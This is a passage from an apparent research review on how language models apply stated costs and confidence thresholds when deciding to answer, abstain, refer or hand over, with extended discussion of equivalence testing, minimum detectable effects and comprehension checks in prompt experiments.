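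A strict threshold can explain only part of the missed emergencies. Catching 48% of emergencies with a 10% false alarm rate gives a d′ of 1.23. The lowest area under the ROC curve in the comparison, 0.95, corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3 if the spreads are equal, and a model with that d′ would catch about 85% of emergencies at the same false alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind. They also report that stating a cost ratio of 5 or 10 for GPT-5 mini, which reportedly powered the service, raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 50% without increasing unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold should have raised both rates, so this improvement looks more like better discriminability.

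The 48% figure is also based on little data, because the main analysis contains only 64 emergencies, made up of 16 versions each of four cases. The recovered cost ratios are more reliable because they use all 1,248 versions and don't depend on the doctors' labels. Measured by these ratios, the default priorities of the 18 configurations ranged from moderately to strongly favouring safety, and they changed with the reasoning setting as well as the model. An operator who turns reasoning up to get better answers may therefore also change how readily the model sends people to hospital.

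Asking a model for its priorities is a poor way to learn them. In the diagnosis study, models' self-reported cost ratios correctly predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while ratios inferred from their behaviour fitted 61% to 82%.

Recent frontier models differ in the same way when they act as agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back on tasks they should not carry out. With correct abstentions counted as hits, GPT-5.5 had a d′ of 1.78 and a c of 0.47, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a d′ of 1.73 and a c of 0.01. If the two underlying distributions have equal spread, GPT-5.5 held back on about 66% of the tasks it should have declined and 9% of those it should have carried out, compared with about 80% and 19% for Opus 4.7. The two models distinguish the tasks about equally well, but GPT-5.5 is more likely to act.

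### Acting on a prediction or handing it over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the model the probability instead of asking for it. In the four main tasks, the model predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt stated the accuracy of a simple rule. For example, one said that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. In a second turn, it chose to act on the prediction or hand the case to a person.

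With no costs stated, every model handed over less often as the quoted accuracy rose. But the accuracy at which the fitted handover rate crossed 50% varied enormously:

| Model | Default threshold for acting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

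Model size did not predict these thresholds. The larger Qwen model was 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5 mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 nano. Several models' handover rates also went up and down as accuracy rose, so a single threshold only roughly summarizes their behavior.

The researchers then told Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5 mini that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing over, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct under that threshold, taking the quoted accuracy as the probability of being right:

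| Costs stated | Extra reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Yes | No | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| No | Yes | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, stating the costs and adding reasoning each did little alone, but together they added 16.8 points. For GPT-5 mini, stating the costs added 11.1 points and extra reasoning added 8.5. Together they added 22.4, slightly more than the sum. According to the paper's introduction, stating costs has no effect by itself, which is roughly true of Qwen but not of GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini can't switch reasoning off completely, so its "no reasoning" runs used the minimal setting. The results with extra reasoning are less precise because those runs used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

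These gains don't show that either model responded to the number four. Both models started with thresholds near 55%, so anything that made them more cautious would have improved their scores, and risk warnings without numbers can do that too. Testing a second ratio would have settled whether the models used the number. If an error were only twice as bad as a handover, the right threshold would be 50%, and GPT-5 mini's threshold should have barely changed. The triage study is stronger evidence because it varied the ratio in both directions.

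DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the quoted accuracy and calculated the accuracy implied by each model's handover rate. The implied accuracies averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while the models' real accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5 mini was close on average, at 80% against a real 78%, but in individual conditions its implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. Even if it applied a 75% threshold perfectly, it would hand over many of the wrong cases unless someone supplied the probability.

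### Why the same model moves in one experiment and not in another

Four studies have now tested GPT-5 mini with stated costs or payoffs:

| Study | Reasoning | Probability | Choice | Response to stated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not reported | Stated by the model in the same reply | Answer or abstain | Almost none |
| Zong and colleagues | Minimal | Stated by the model in the same reply | Answer or say "I don't know" | None to a larger penalty, large to a larger reward for abstaining |
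| Yamin and colleagues, triage | Minimal | Not in the prompt | Send or don't send | Very little |
| Yamin and colleagues, triage | Medium or high | Not in the prompt | Send or don't send | Close to the stated ratio |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Minimal | Quoted in the prompt | Act or hand over | 11 points more correct |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Medium | Quoted in the prompt | Act or hand over | 14 points more correct |

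(One row is uncertain. Zong and colleagues call their model GPT-5 mini, but their appendix gives its technical name as "openai/gpt-5.5".)

Reasoning is the best-supported explanation for the difference. When the triage study changed the reasoning setting with the same model and prompts, GPT-5 mini went from hardly moving its threshold to following the costs closely. If RiskEval ran GPT-5 mini with little reasoning, that could explain its flat result there.

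But reasoning isn't always enough. RiskEval included DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reason before they answer, and neither abstained noticeably more as the penalty rose. Wu and colleagues found something similar with two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. These are their average scores on hard science questions when a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0:

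| Prompt | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the scoring | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Scoring stated | −1.74 | −1.41 |
| Separate prompts for answer, confidence and decision | −0.52 | −0.23 |

Reasoning isn't always necessary either. GPT-5.4 followed the triage costs at its lowest reasoning setting. The four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested had to reply with a single digit, and all of them still abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not by the right amounts.

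The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons. Wu and colleagues asked their six ordinary models to write out their reasoning before answering, but the models often did not calculate an expected score. Using separate prompts raised the models' scores and also made this calculation much more common. The triage prompt told models to minimise the expected cost, which may have led them to do the same calculation. Neither study tests this directly, because separate prompts change more than whether models do the calculation, and the triage study did not test models with the same costs but without the instruction to minimise them.

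#### A probability in the prompt

Quoting a probability also changes how models decide. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues added either the true probability of disease or the model's own estimate from a separate conversation. They then measured how many of the model's decisions fitted a single set of costs:

| Model | No probability in the prompt | Model's own estimate added | True probability added |
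|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Every model became more consistent when the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, even though it could have worked out that estimate itself. Models also deferred less, as though the penalty for deferring had increased. Quoting a probability therefore does more than correct a model's beliefs, and results from prompts that include one may not apply to prompts without one.

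Moon showed Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 an answer, the probability that it was correct and a threshold, and had them choose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But both were among the models that hardly abstained more at higher thresholds when they had to judge their own answers. The scores come from just 20 questions, so their exact values are uncertain.

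Moon's 12 smaller checkpoints averaged only 0.04 when the prompt quoted a probability alongside a question, and 0.18 when it gave the same numbers without the question. Wu and colleagues likewise found that models handle a plain gamble much better than the same payoffs attached to a question. Together, these results make it fairly clear that having to deal with a question makes it harder for models to apply the threshold.

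This could explain why GPT-5 mini, at minimal reasoning, responded to the stated costs in the handover study but hardly at all in triage. In the handover study, the model had already made its prediction and could read the probability in the prompt. No experiment has removed these two aids one at a time while varying the stated costs, so we don't know how much each one contributes.

#### The kind of choice, the difficulty and the wording

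In triage, the model chooses between two actions, either of which may be the right advice. In RiskEval, it chooses whether to answer, after training that may have favoured answering. The relevant probability in triage is the chance that a patient is seriously ill, while in RiskEval it is the chance that the model is right. Either difference could affect whether a model follows a stated threshold, but none of these studies tested a model on the same cases in both forms.

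The diagnosis study provides a little evidence against the idea that options to hold back, such as deferring, are especially hard to steer. Its prompts gave the cost of deferring and the costs of the two errors. Models' implied balance between the two errors moved the wrong way more often than their implied cost of deferring.

Question difficulty is a weaker candidate explanation, because models in RiskEval rarely abstained on either easy or hard questions. A confident model has little reason to abstain on easy questions, but GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on the hardest set was low enough that it should have declined many of those questions at high penalties. Hard questions might still make a threshold harder to apply by taking up more of the model's reasoning, but nobody has tested this.

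The prompts also differ in wording. The triage prompt told the model that it had "decision analysis training" and should minimise the expected cost. RiskEval stated the scoring and asked for the model's best answer, but did not tell it to maximise its score. Adding that instruction may not be enough, since stating the payoffs still helped very little when Wu and colleagues told models to score as high as possible.

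For some models, wording can determine whether they respond to a stated threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B did so only after they rewrote the prompt. Wording might also explain RiskEval's result for GPT-5 mini, but that is still a guess. A direct test would give GPT-5 mini RiskEval's questions with the triage study's instruction to minimise expected cost, once at minimal reasoning and once at high.

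## How large an effect can a null result rule out?

When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer, their models still answered almost every question. This is a null effect, meaning that researchers detect no difference between two prompts. Invariance is the stronger claim that the prompt changes the behaviour by less than a small, stated margin. A null effect supports invariance only if the experiment would have detected a change larger than that margin.

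### Why a non-significant difference proves little

Suppose a model abstains on 20% of 1,000 questions. With an added instruction, it abstains on 21% of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79/1,000) = 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The observed difference is only about half a standard error, so it is nowhere near significant (p = 0.58). But it lies exactly as far from a true effect of 2 points as from a true effect of zero, so the data fit both about equally well. If the instruction really added 2 points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about four times in five.

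Researchers often overlook that a non-significant result does not by itself show that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

Very large experiments have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

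### The smallest effect an experiment can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the true effect that an experiment would find significant 80% of the time. With the usual 5% significance level, it is

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the example, the detectable effect is 5.1 points. Smaller effects can still reach significance, and one 70% as large (3.5 points) would do so half the time.

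Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the smallest detectable effect before running a test, to see whether the test is worth running. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) treats a wording effect of 27.6 points in one coding model as neither shown nor ruled out, because the smallest detectable effect for that model was 34.9 points.

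The detectable effect describes an experiment's sensitivity, so two experiments of the same size have roughly the same detectable effect even if one observes a difference of 1 point and the other 3 points. Researchers need an equivalence test to find out which effects a particular result excludes.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin M, the smallest effect that would matter to them, and then try to reject effects that large. Lakens explains the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). If D is the observed difference, both of these must hold:

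(D + M)/SE > 1.645

(D − M)/SE < −1.645

The first test rejects a fall of M or more, and the second rejects a rise of M or more. Running both is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −M and +M. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) stresses that the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test puts its whole 5% error rate in one tail.

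The 90% interval in the example runs from −2.0 to +4.0 points. It fits inside a margin of 5 points but not inside a margin of 2, so the experiment rules out a 5-point change but not a 2-point increase. With the 2-point margin, the result is what Lakens calls undetermined, meaning neither statistically different from zero nor statistically equivalent to it. A result can also be both different and equivalent, when a large sample detects a real but tiny effect.

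If the instruction truly had no effect, researchers would need about 1,100 questions per prompt for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 6,900 with a 2-point margin.

The margin needs a justification. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers studying back pain use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because that is where patients start to feel "slightly better". When a prompt states a confidence threshold, the instruction suggests a margin. Suppose that a model puts its chance of being right between 75% and 90% on 12% of the questions. If it followed the rule, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 would increase abstention by 12 percentage points. Ruling out a 5-point increase would then show that abstention rose by less than half the amount the rule requires.

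When theory and practice suggest no margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample can test. This is convenient, but it makes the margin wide when the sample is small. With 100 questions per prompt, the margin in the example would be about 17 points.

### The Bayesian version

Bayesian researchers combine a prior, meaning what they believed before the experiment, with the data to get a probability for every possible effect. They use a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects that they treat as zero. *Analysis of Bayesian posterior significance and effect size indices* gives the example of a trial in which researchers ignore any difference in body weight under 1 kg.

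Under a common rule from the psychologist John Kruschke, researchers take the interval of most plausible values that contains 95% of the probability. They accept practical equivalence if this interval falls inside the region of practical equivalence, reject it if the interval falls outside, and withhold judgement if the interval overlaps the edge. Servajean and Servajean's cut-off of 0.1 came from a region of this kind.

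With a flat prior, the interval in the abstention example runs from −2.5 to +4.5 points. It lies within ±5 points but extends past both ends of ±2, which matches the equivalence test. The Bayesian analysis also gives a probability of about 66% that the true effect is smaller than 2 points in either direction, but that figure depends on the prior. A sceptical prior with more than 95% of its probability within ±2 points would satisfy the rule before any data were collected.

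### What pairing gains

The example used different questions for each prompt. Running both prompts on the same questions removes the noise that comes from one set being harder than the other. Only questions where the reply changes then carry information about the difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the approximate standard error as

SE = √(share of items that change / number of items)

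Suppose that the instruction makes the model decline 30 of 1,000 questions it had answered, and answer 20 it had declined. Abstention again rises by 1 point, but the result is much more informative. All figures are in percentage points:

| Design | Standard error | 90% interval | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate questions per prompt | 1.8 | −2.0 to +4.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 separate questions per prompt | 5.7 | −8.4 to +10.4 | 16.0 |
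| Same 1,000 questions, 50 replies change | 0.7 | −0.2 to +2.2 | 2.0 |

With 100 separate questions, the same 1-point difference can't rule out even a 10-point rise. Pairing 1,000 questions gives about the same precision as asking 6,500 separate questions per prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and Miller both describe this gain as free. The gain shrinks as more replies change between prompts. If the replies under the two prompts were unrelated, about 326 would change and pairing would add no precision.

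Pairing can't make up for a very small set of questions. If the replies to five of 100 questions changed, all in the same direction, an exact test would still give p = 0.06.

Sampling several replies to each question also lowers the detectable effect when the replies vary at random. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But replies to the same question tend to be alike, so they can't replace new questions. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback*, 13 runs of each task gave as much information as about one to five independent runs, depending on the model and the outcome. Answers to related questions also tend to be alike. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

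### How a real effect can hide

Even a precise result can miss a real effect if the experiment measures the wrong thing.

A small shift in a model's threshold changes its abstention rate less when that rate is already close to 0% or 100%. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations of the evidence would raise abstention from 50% to 62%, but from 98% to only 99%. Moon's checkpoints were near the ceiling, since they already abstained on 93% of the questions at the lowest threshold. An equivalence test in percentage points can be even more misleading. A model that abstains on 98% of the questions can't rise by 5 points, so a 5-point margin rules out an increase that was never possible. Setting the margin in c or log-odds would avoid this.

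In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a newer model takes over the scoring of research proposals, and found an extreme case of saturation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote a different justification for each. Rewording the scoring instructions restored part of the spread. On 48 test proposals, the standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the previous version of the model.

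Opposite changes can cancel in the average. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the new model was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, with a 95% interval that included zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. Opposite changes also cancelled in GPT-5.4's accuracy under Liu and Han's instruction to act.

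Some tests detect only changes in average accuracy. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 models the same 108 logic questions in four versions and concluded that the models' behaviour was mostly invariant. They relied on McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed in each direction. If 20 answers became right and 20 became wrong, the test would find no difference, although more than a third of the answers had changed. They also inferred invariance from p-values above 0.1, but with 108 questions and 30% of the answers changing, the test could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 15 percentage points or more.

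A binary reply can stay the same even when its log-odds change. If an instruction raises the log-odds of abstaining from −4 to −1, the probability of abstaining rises from 2% to 27%, but greedy decoding still produces an answer. Laubrock's test of stated base rates contained such cases. When a single token determines the reply, Miller recommends analysing that token's probability directly. In an example where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, this cuts the variance by two thirds compared with grading one sampled reply, while greedy decoding doesn't reduce it at all.

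The grader may also miss the change. If it counts only the words "I don't know" as an abstention, and the instruction leads the model to write "I can't confirm this" instead, true abstention could rise from 20% to 35% while the recorded rate rises only to 21%. Raganato and colleagues marked as wrong every reply that did not begin with "yes" or "no", which affected about 30% of the replies from one model family. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, gave refusals the worst possible rating, then repeated the analysis without them. Claude's error score on safety questions fell from 46.1% to 43.8%. Reporting both results, as they did, at least shows how much the score depends on how refusals are coded.

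### Wordings are a sample too

The calculations so far treat the questions as a sample but each prompt's wording as fixed. A study that uses one wording can only support conclusions about that wording. If Kumaran and colleagues had kept their original prompt, they would have found Gemma 3 27B almost unresponsive to most stated thresholds.

If abstention varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing one wording of each prompt adds 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, of uncertainty. Adding questions does not reduce this uncertainty. In the example with 1,000 separate questions, it widens the 90% interval to between −6.6 and +8.6 points. Spreading the same questions over ten wordings of each prompt narrows the interval to between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

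Ignoring wording can also produce false positives. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 replies to each prompt, the share of "yes" rose from 87.0% to 94.8%. An ordinary test would call this a highly significant difference, but few users would care about it. (One description of the experiment gives the second question as whether Fisher was "a great man", so the full stops may not have been the only change.)

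Their solution is a composite null hypothesis. Instead of asking whether a new prompt matches one original prompt, they ask whether it falls within the range produced by harmless rewordings. They draw m rewordings, collect r replies to each, and calculate the share of "yes" replies, p_j. They do the same for the new prompt to get p′, and find its distance from the nearest rewording:

T = min |p_j − p′|

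The test flags a difference only if T exceeds a cut-off chosen to limit false alarms. With a set of 72 wordings, it rarely flagged the full stops. It readily flagged the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and it flagged the subtler change to "geneticist" when there were enough replies.

The experiment took about 24 million replies, which cost only about $200 with a small model. The method's guarantee assumes that the rewordings' rates are spread evenly over their range, but the observed rates were not. Adding rewordings without adding replies also makes real differences harder to find, because one noisy estimate may fall near the new prompt's rate by chance.

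A wide range of harmless variation can also hide a real effect. In one run, the estimated range was 90% to 100%, so an instruction that moved the rate from 91% to 98% would count as no change, even if it did so under every wording. To detect an effect like that, researchers would have to compare many wordings, each with and without the instruction.

### A bound computed afterwards is not a margin

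Zhang and Yang also tested whether the old and new judges would agree more if both received the same facts about each proposal. The facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations (95% CI −0.04 to 0.16). They had registered the test in advance but had not set a margin, so they afterwards calculated the smallest margin that the result would pass, 0.143.

Zhang and Yang call 0.143 an exclusion bound, meaning that the result rules out effects of that size or larger but doesn't establish that a smaller effect is negligible. The gap between the judges was about 0.3, so the facts could still have reduced it by almost half. The result would have counted as equivalence if Zhang and Yang had set a margin of 0.2 in advance, but it would have been undetermined with a margin of 0.1.

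The size of the bound also matters for another of their results. An exploratory analysis had suggested that describing a proposal's actual flaws narrowed the gap by 0.21 more than describing flaws taken from another proposal. The main text reports that a replication with the Mistral judges "returned null". But the replication's exclusion bound was 0.427, and its 95% interval, from −0.49 to +0.33, includes the original 0.21. The appendix more accurately calls the replication inconclusive.

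Statisticians disagree about how much weight such bounds deserve. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that researchers will always find equivalence if they set the margin just outside their confidence interval. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, reply that the bound is still useful as an upper limit on the effect, because readers often need different margins and can compare the bound with whatever effect size matters to them. They add that researchers must choose the confidence level beforehand, because the ordinary guarantee no longer holds if they calculate bounds at several levels and pick the most convenient one.

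For prompt experiments, it seems better to report the bound by default, since few people agree on how many points of abstention are negligible. A claim of invariance still needs a margin justified independently of the data being tested. Aledhari and colleagues found all 28 pairs among eight models equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but only 24 with a margin of 3. They describe the 5-point margin as pre-specified but justify it by gaps between models in the same data.

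A margin set in advance can still be a bad one. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran that met their pre-specified margin, a difference of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. American regulators judged the margin too generous and were also concerned about liver damage, so they refused to approve the drug.

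## Was the instruction understood?

Suppose researchers raise the stated penalty for a wrong answer, and their experiment is precise enough to rule out any change in abstention that would matter. That result still has at least five possible explanations:

| What may have happened | How to check | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The text never reached the model | Save the exact text sent and the raw reply | Whether the model used the text |
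| The model misunderstood the rule | In a separate conversation, ask it to state the rule or compute the break-even probability | Whether it uses the rule while answering a question |
| It understood the rule but didn't apply it | Supply the probability of being right, or reverse the instruction | Why it failed |
| It applied the rule, but its confidence was above every threshold tested | Make the penalty stronger, and compare the model's confidence with the threshold | Whether the decision depends on the confidence the model states |
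| The behaviour doesn't depend on the instruction | Try several wordings and add a positive control | What an untried wording would do |

A positive control is a change already known to move the behaviour. Moon's "I abstain" line would be suitable, since it raised abstention from 20% to 91%. If the control also has no effect, the experiment could not have detected a response to the penalty. If it works, the model can abstain and the grader can detect it, but the model may still have ignored the penalty.

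### What went in and what came out

Researchers usually write a prompt as separate messages, which software joins into one text for the model, and parts can get lost in this step. For example, some models have no place for a system prompt, so Noël (2026) had to move an instruction into the user's message for Gemma 2 2B in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Very long prompts may also lose their beginning or end.

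To check that a prompt reached the model, researchers can print the final input text if the model is open. If it is closed, they can use the prompt to request something mentioned nowhere else, such as a numerical confidence. A reply that includes it shows that the prompt reached the model.

The replies need checking too. Moon tested a version of SmolLM3 from before instruction tuning, which abstained on 72% of the questions at a threshold of 50% and on 73% at a threshold of 90%. It scored above zero under the rule at 75%, unlike any of Moon's 12 main checkpoints. But at that threshold 99% of its replies hit the length limit, and the grader counted many of the cut-off replies as abstentions. The model had not yet learned to give short answers, so its nearly constant abstention rate is not evidence of how it treats thresholds.

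### Stating a rule is easier than using it

Experimenters who work with people often use a manipulation check, asking participants after the task what the instructions were or whether the situation felt as risky as intended. In a comprehension check, which comes before the task, they might ask which of two choices would earn more under the payment rule.

Both kinds of check have known side effects. A question about the payment rule draws attention to it, so people may follow the rule more closely or guess what the study is about. Excluding participants who fail can also bias the comparison, because if one instruction is harder to understand, more of the less attentive participants may be excluded from that group.

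With a language model, researchers can avoid drawing attention to the rule by asking about it in a separate conversation, provided the system carries no memory between conversations. Asking in the same conversation would add the question and the model's reply to the prompt, so the experiment would test a different prompt. But a separate conversation only shows whether the model can interpret the rule when it has no other task.

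A good comprehension question has an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10 and abstaining scores 0. A model can copy the penalty from the prompt, but it has to work out the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. That probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

Even a correct explanation doesn't show that a model will use what it has explained. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They misjudged whether an example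 fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this is surprising because a definition is a good test for people. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and anyone with one of those misunderstandings would get the definition wrong. If models can misunderstand a concept in other ways, a model could define it correctly and still misunderstand it. Some of the failures may have another cause, since the psychology examples came from Reddit posts on which even experts could disagree. A scoring rule is also simpler than most of the 32 concepts, but a model that can state a rule may still be unable to use it.

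Asking the model to make a choice is a stronger test than asking for an explanation. Wu and colleagues did this with their plain gamble, which they wrote in 100 different ways, for example with doors in place of boxes. When the payoffs made declining the best choice, the models almost always declined. But a model that was reluctant to gamble at all would have done the same, so a comprehension check also needs cases where gambling is the right choice. Wu and colleagues included payoffs that favoured gambling, for which the correct refusal rate is zero. Only six of nine refusal rates were closer to zero in these cases than on the science questions. General reluctance may therefore explain part of the models' success when declining was correct.

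### Asking for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave an early warning that models can do well without following their instructions, in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described this task, while others described a different one, such as judging whether the text was sports news, or included an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes for soup stock.

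In most of the experiments, the models also received between 4 and 256 labelled examples. They learned as fast with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones, and often as fast with misleading ones. Webson and Pavlick base their argument on how small the differences were, not on their lack of statistical significance.

The labelled examples weaken this evidence, because their labels were correct for the real task even when the prompt described a different one. A model therefore did best by ignoring a misleading prompt. The results without examples are more convincing. T0++, an early instruction-tuned model, got 78% right when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored only 52.7%.

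Webson and Pavlick consider two other explanations. A model may be too poor at the task for any instruction to help (a lack of competence), or it may ignore the instruction (a lack of compliance). They reject the idea that the models ignored their prompts entirely, because the models did much worse when given only the two sentences. Swapping the answer words, so that "no" meant that one sentence followed from the other, also lowered one model's median accuracy by 22 points after 32 examples. The swap serves as a positive control, showing that the models responded strongly to some words in the prompt even though they hardly responded to the description of the task.

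Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people, like the models, ignore irrelevant instructions and do the underlying task well. But unlike the models, people followed deliberately misleading instructions. Good performance with an irrelevant instruction is therefore poor evidence of misunderstanding. An instruction that calls for a different answer is a much better test of understanding.

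Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied this test to recent models. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 multiple-choice questions, texts to classify as positive or negative, and arithmetic problems. Each model first did the task normally. It then received an instruction to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the correct number. The failure rate is

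P(usual answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

By counting only questions that the model had answered correctly, Farajidizaji and Raina largely separate a lack of competence from a failure to follow the instruction. These are the results for a reading test, averaged over three wordings:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, normal instruction | Failure rate, told to choose a wrong option |
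|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 96% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 81% |
| 9 | 93% | 25% |
| 27 | 95% | 4% |

The smallest models could do the task but almost never changed their answers, while the largest nearly always changed theirs. Accuracy rose by only 14 points between the 2-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, but the failure rate fell by 94 points.

A high failure rate shows that the instruction didn't take effect, but not why. The models had to reply without reasoning, so they had to find the right answer and avoid it in a single step. A low failure rate can also mislead, because in the arithmetic task any number other than the usual answer avoids a failure, even if it isn't twice the correct number.

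Wording mattered a great deal for the middle sizes. When the 9-billion-parameter model was told to report the opposite sentiment of financial news, its failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. For three values, that requires a rate below 7% for one wording and above 84% for another. A researcher who tried just one wording could have concluded that the model followed the instruction almost perfectly or that it mostly ignored it, and testing more questions would not have fixed this. Noël found the same when studying whether a model's activations show that it recognises a test. Extra prompts made comparisons between models more reliable, while extra test items barely did.

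Researchers can reverse a stated penalty by deducting points for abstaining instead of for wrong answers. A model that becomes more cautious at any mention of lost points would then abstain more under both rules, while a model that understood the rules would abstain more when wrong answers lose points and less when abstaining does. The results can be hard to interpret if the reversed rule is too strange. A model told to answer only when it is probably wrong may fail because it tends not to follow such odd requests, even if it understands ordinary penalties.

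### Supplying the probability

A model that understands a threshold may still fail to follow it because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon removed this obstacle by supplying the probability in the prompt. For each of 50 questions, Moon told the model that its earlier answer had a probability c of being correct, added the threshold rule, and asked it to choose between giving that answer and abstaining. Moon varied c from 20% to 95% and the threshold t from 50% to 90%, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to giving the answer.

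Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should matter only when c lies between the two. Moon's responsiveness score uses this. For each value of c, let

drop(c) = P(give, t = 50%) − P(give, t = 90%)

The score is then

score = mean drop for c = 60, 70, 80 and 85% − mean drop for c = 20, 40 and 95%

For the first four values of c, a model that follows the rule exactly answers at the lower threshold and abstains at the higher one. For the other three, it makes the same choice at both thresholds. It therefore scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. Subtracting the second mean removes the effect of any general increase in caution. If the higher threshold made a model 15 percentage points less likely to answer at every value of c, the score would still be 0.

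The 12 main checkpoints averaged 0.037 (95% CI 0.034 to 0.039), compared with 0.182 in an abstract version with no real question or answer. The three Tulu 3 checkpoints improved most, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. The abstract version used only one prompt for each combination of numbers, so its results may depend on the wording.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model puts the threshold in the wrong place. If its decisions changed at exactly the right probabilities but only gradually, it could score as little as 0.22, or even 0.05. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. These are the results for three of the four final checkpoints:

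| Model | Crossing, t = 50% | Crossing, t = 75% | Crossing, t = 90% | Weight on the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 50% | 75% | 90% | 1 |
| OLMo 3 | 55% | 64% | 68% | 0.92 |
| SmolLM3 | 40% | 55% | 62% | 0.51 |
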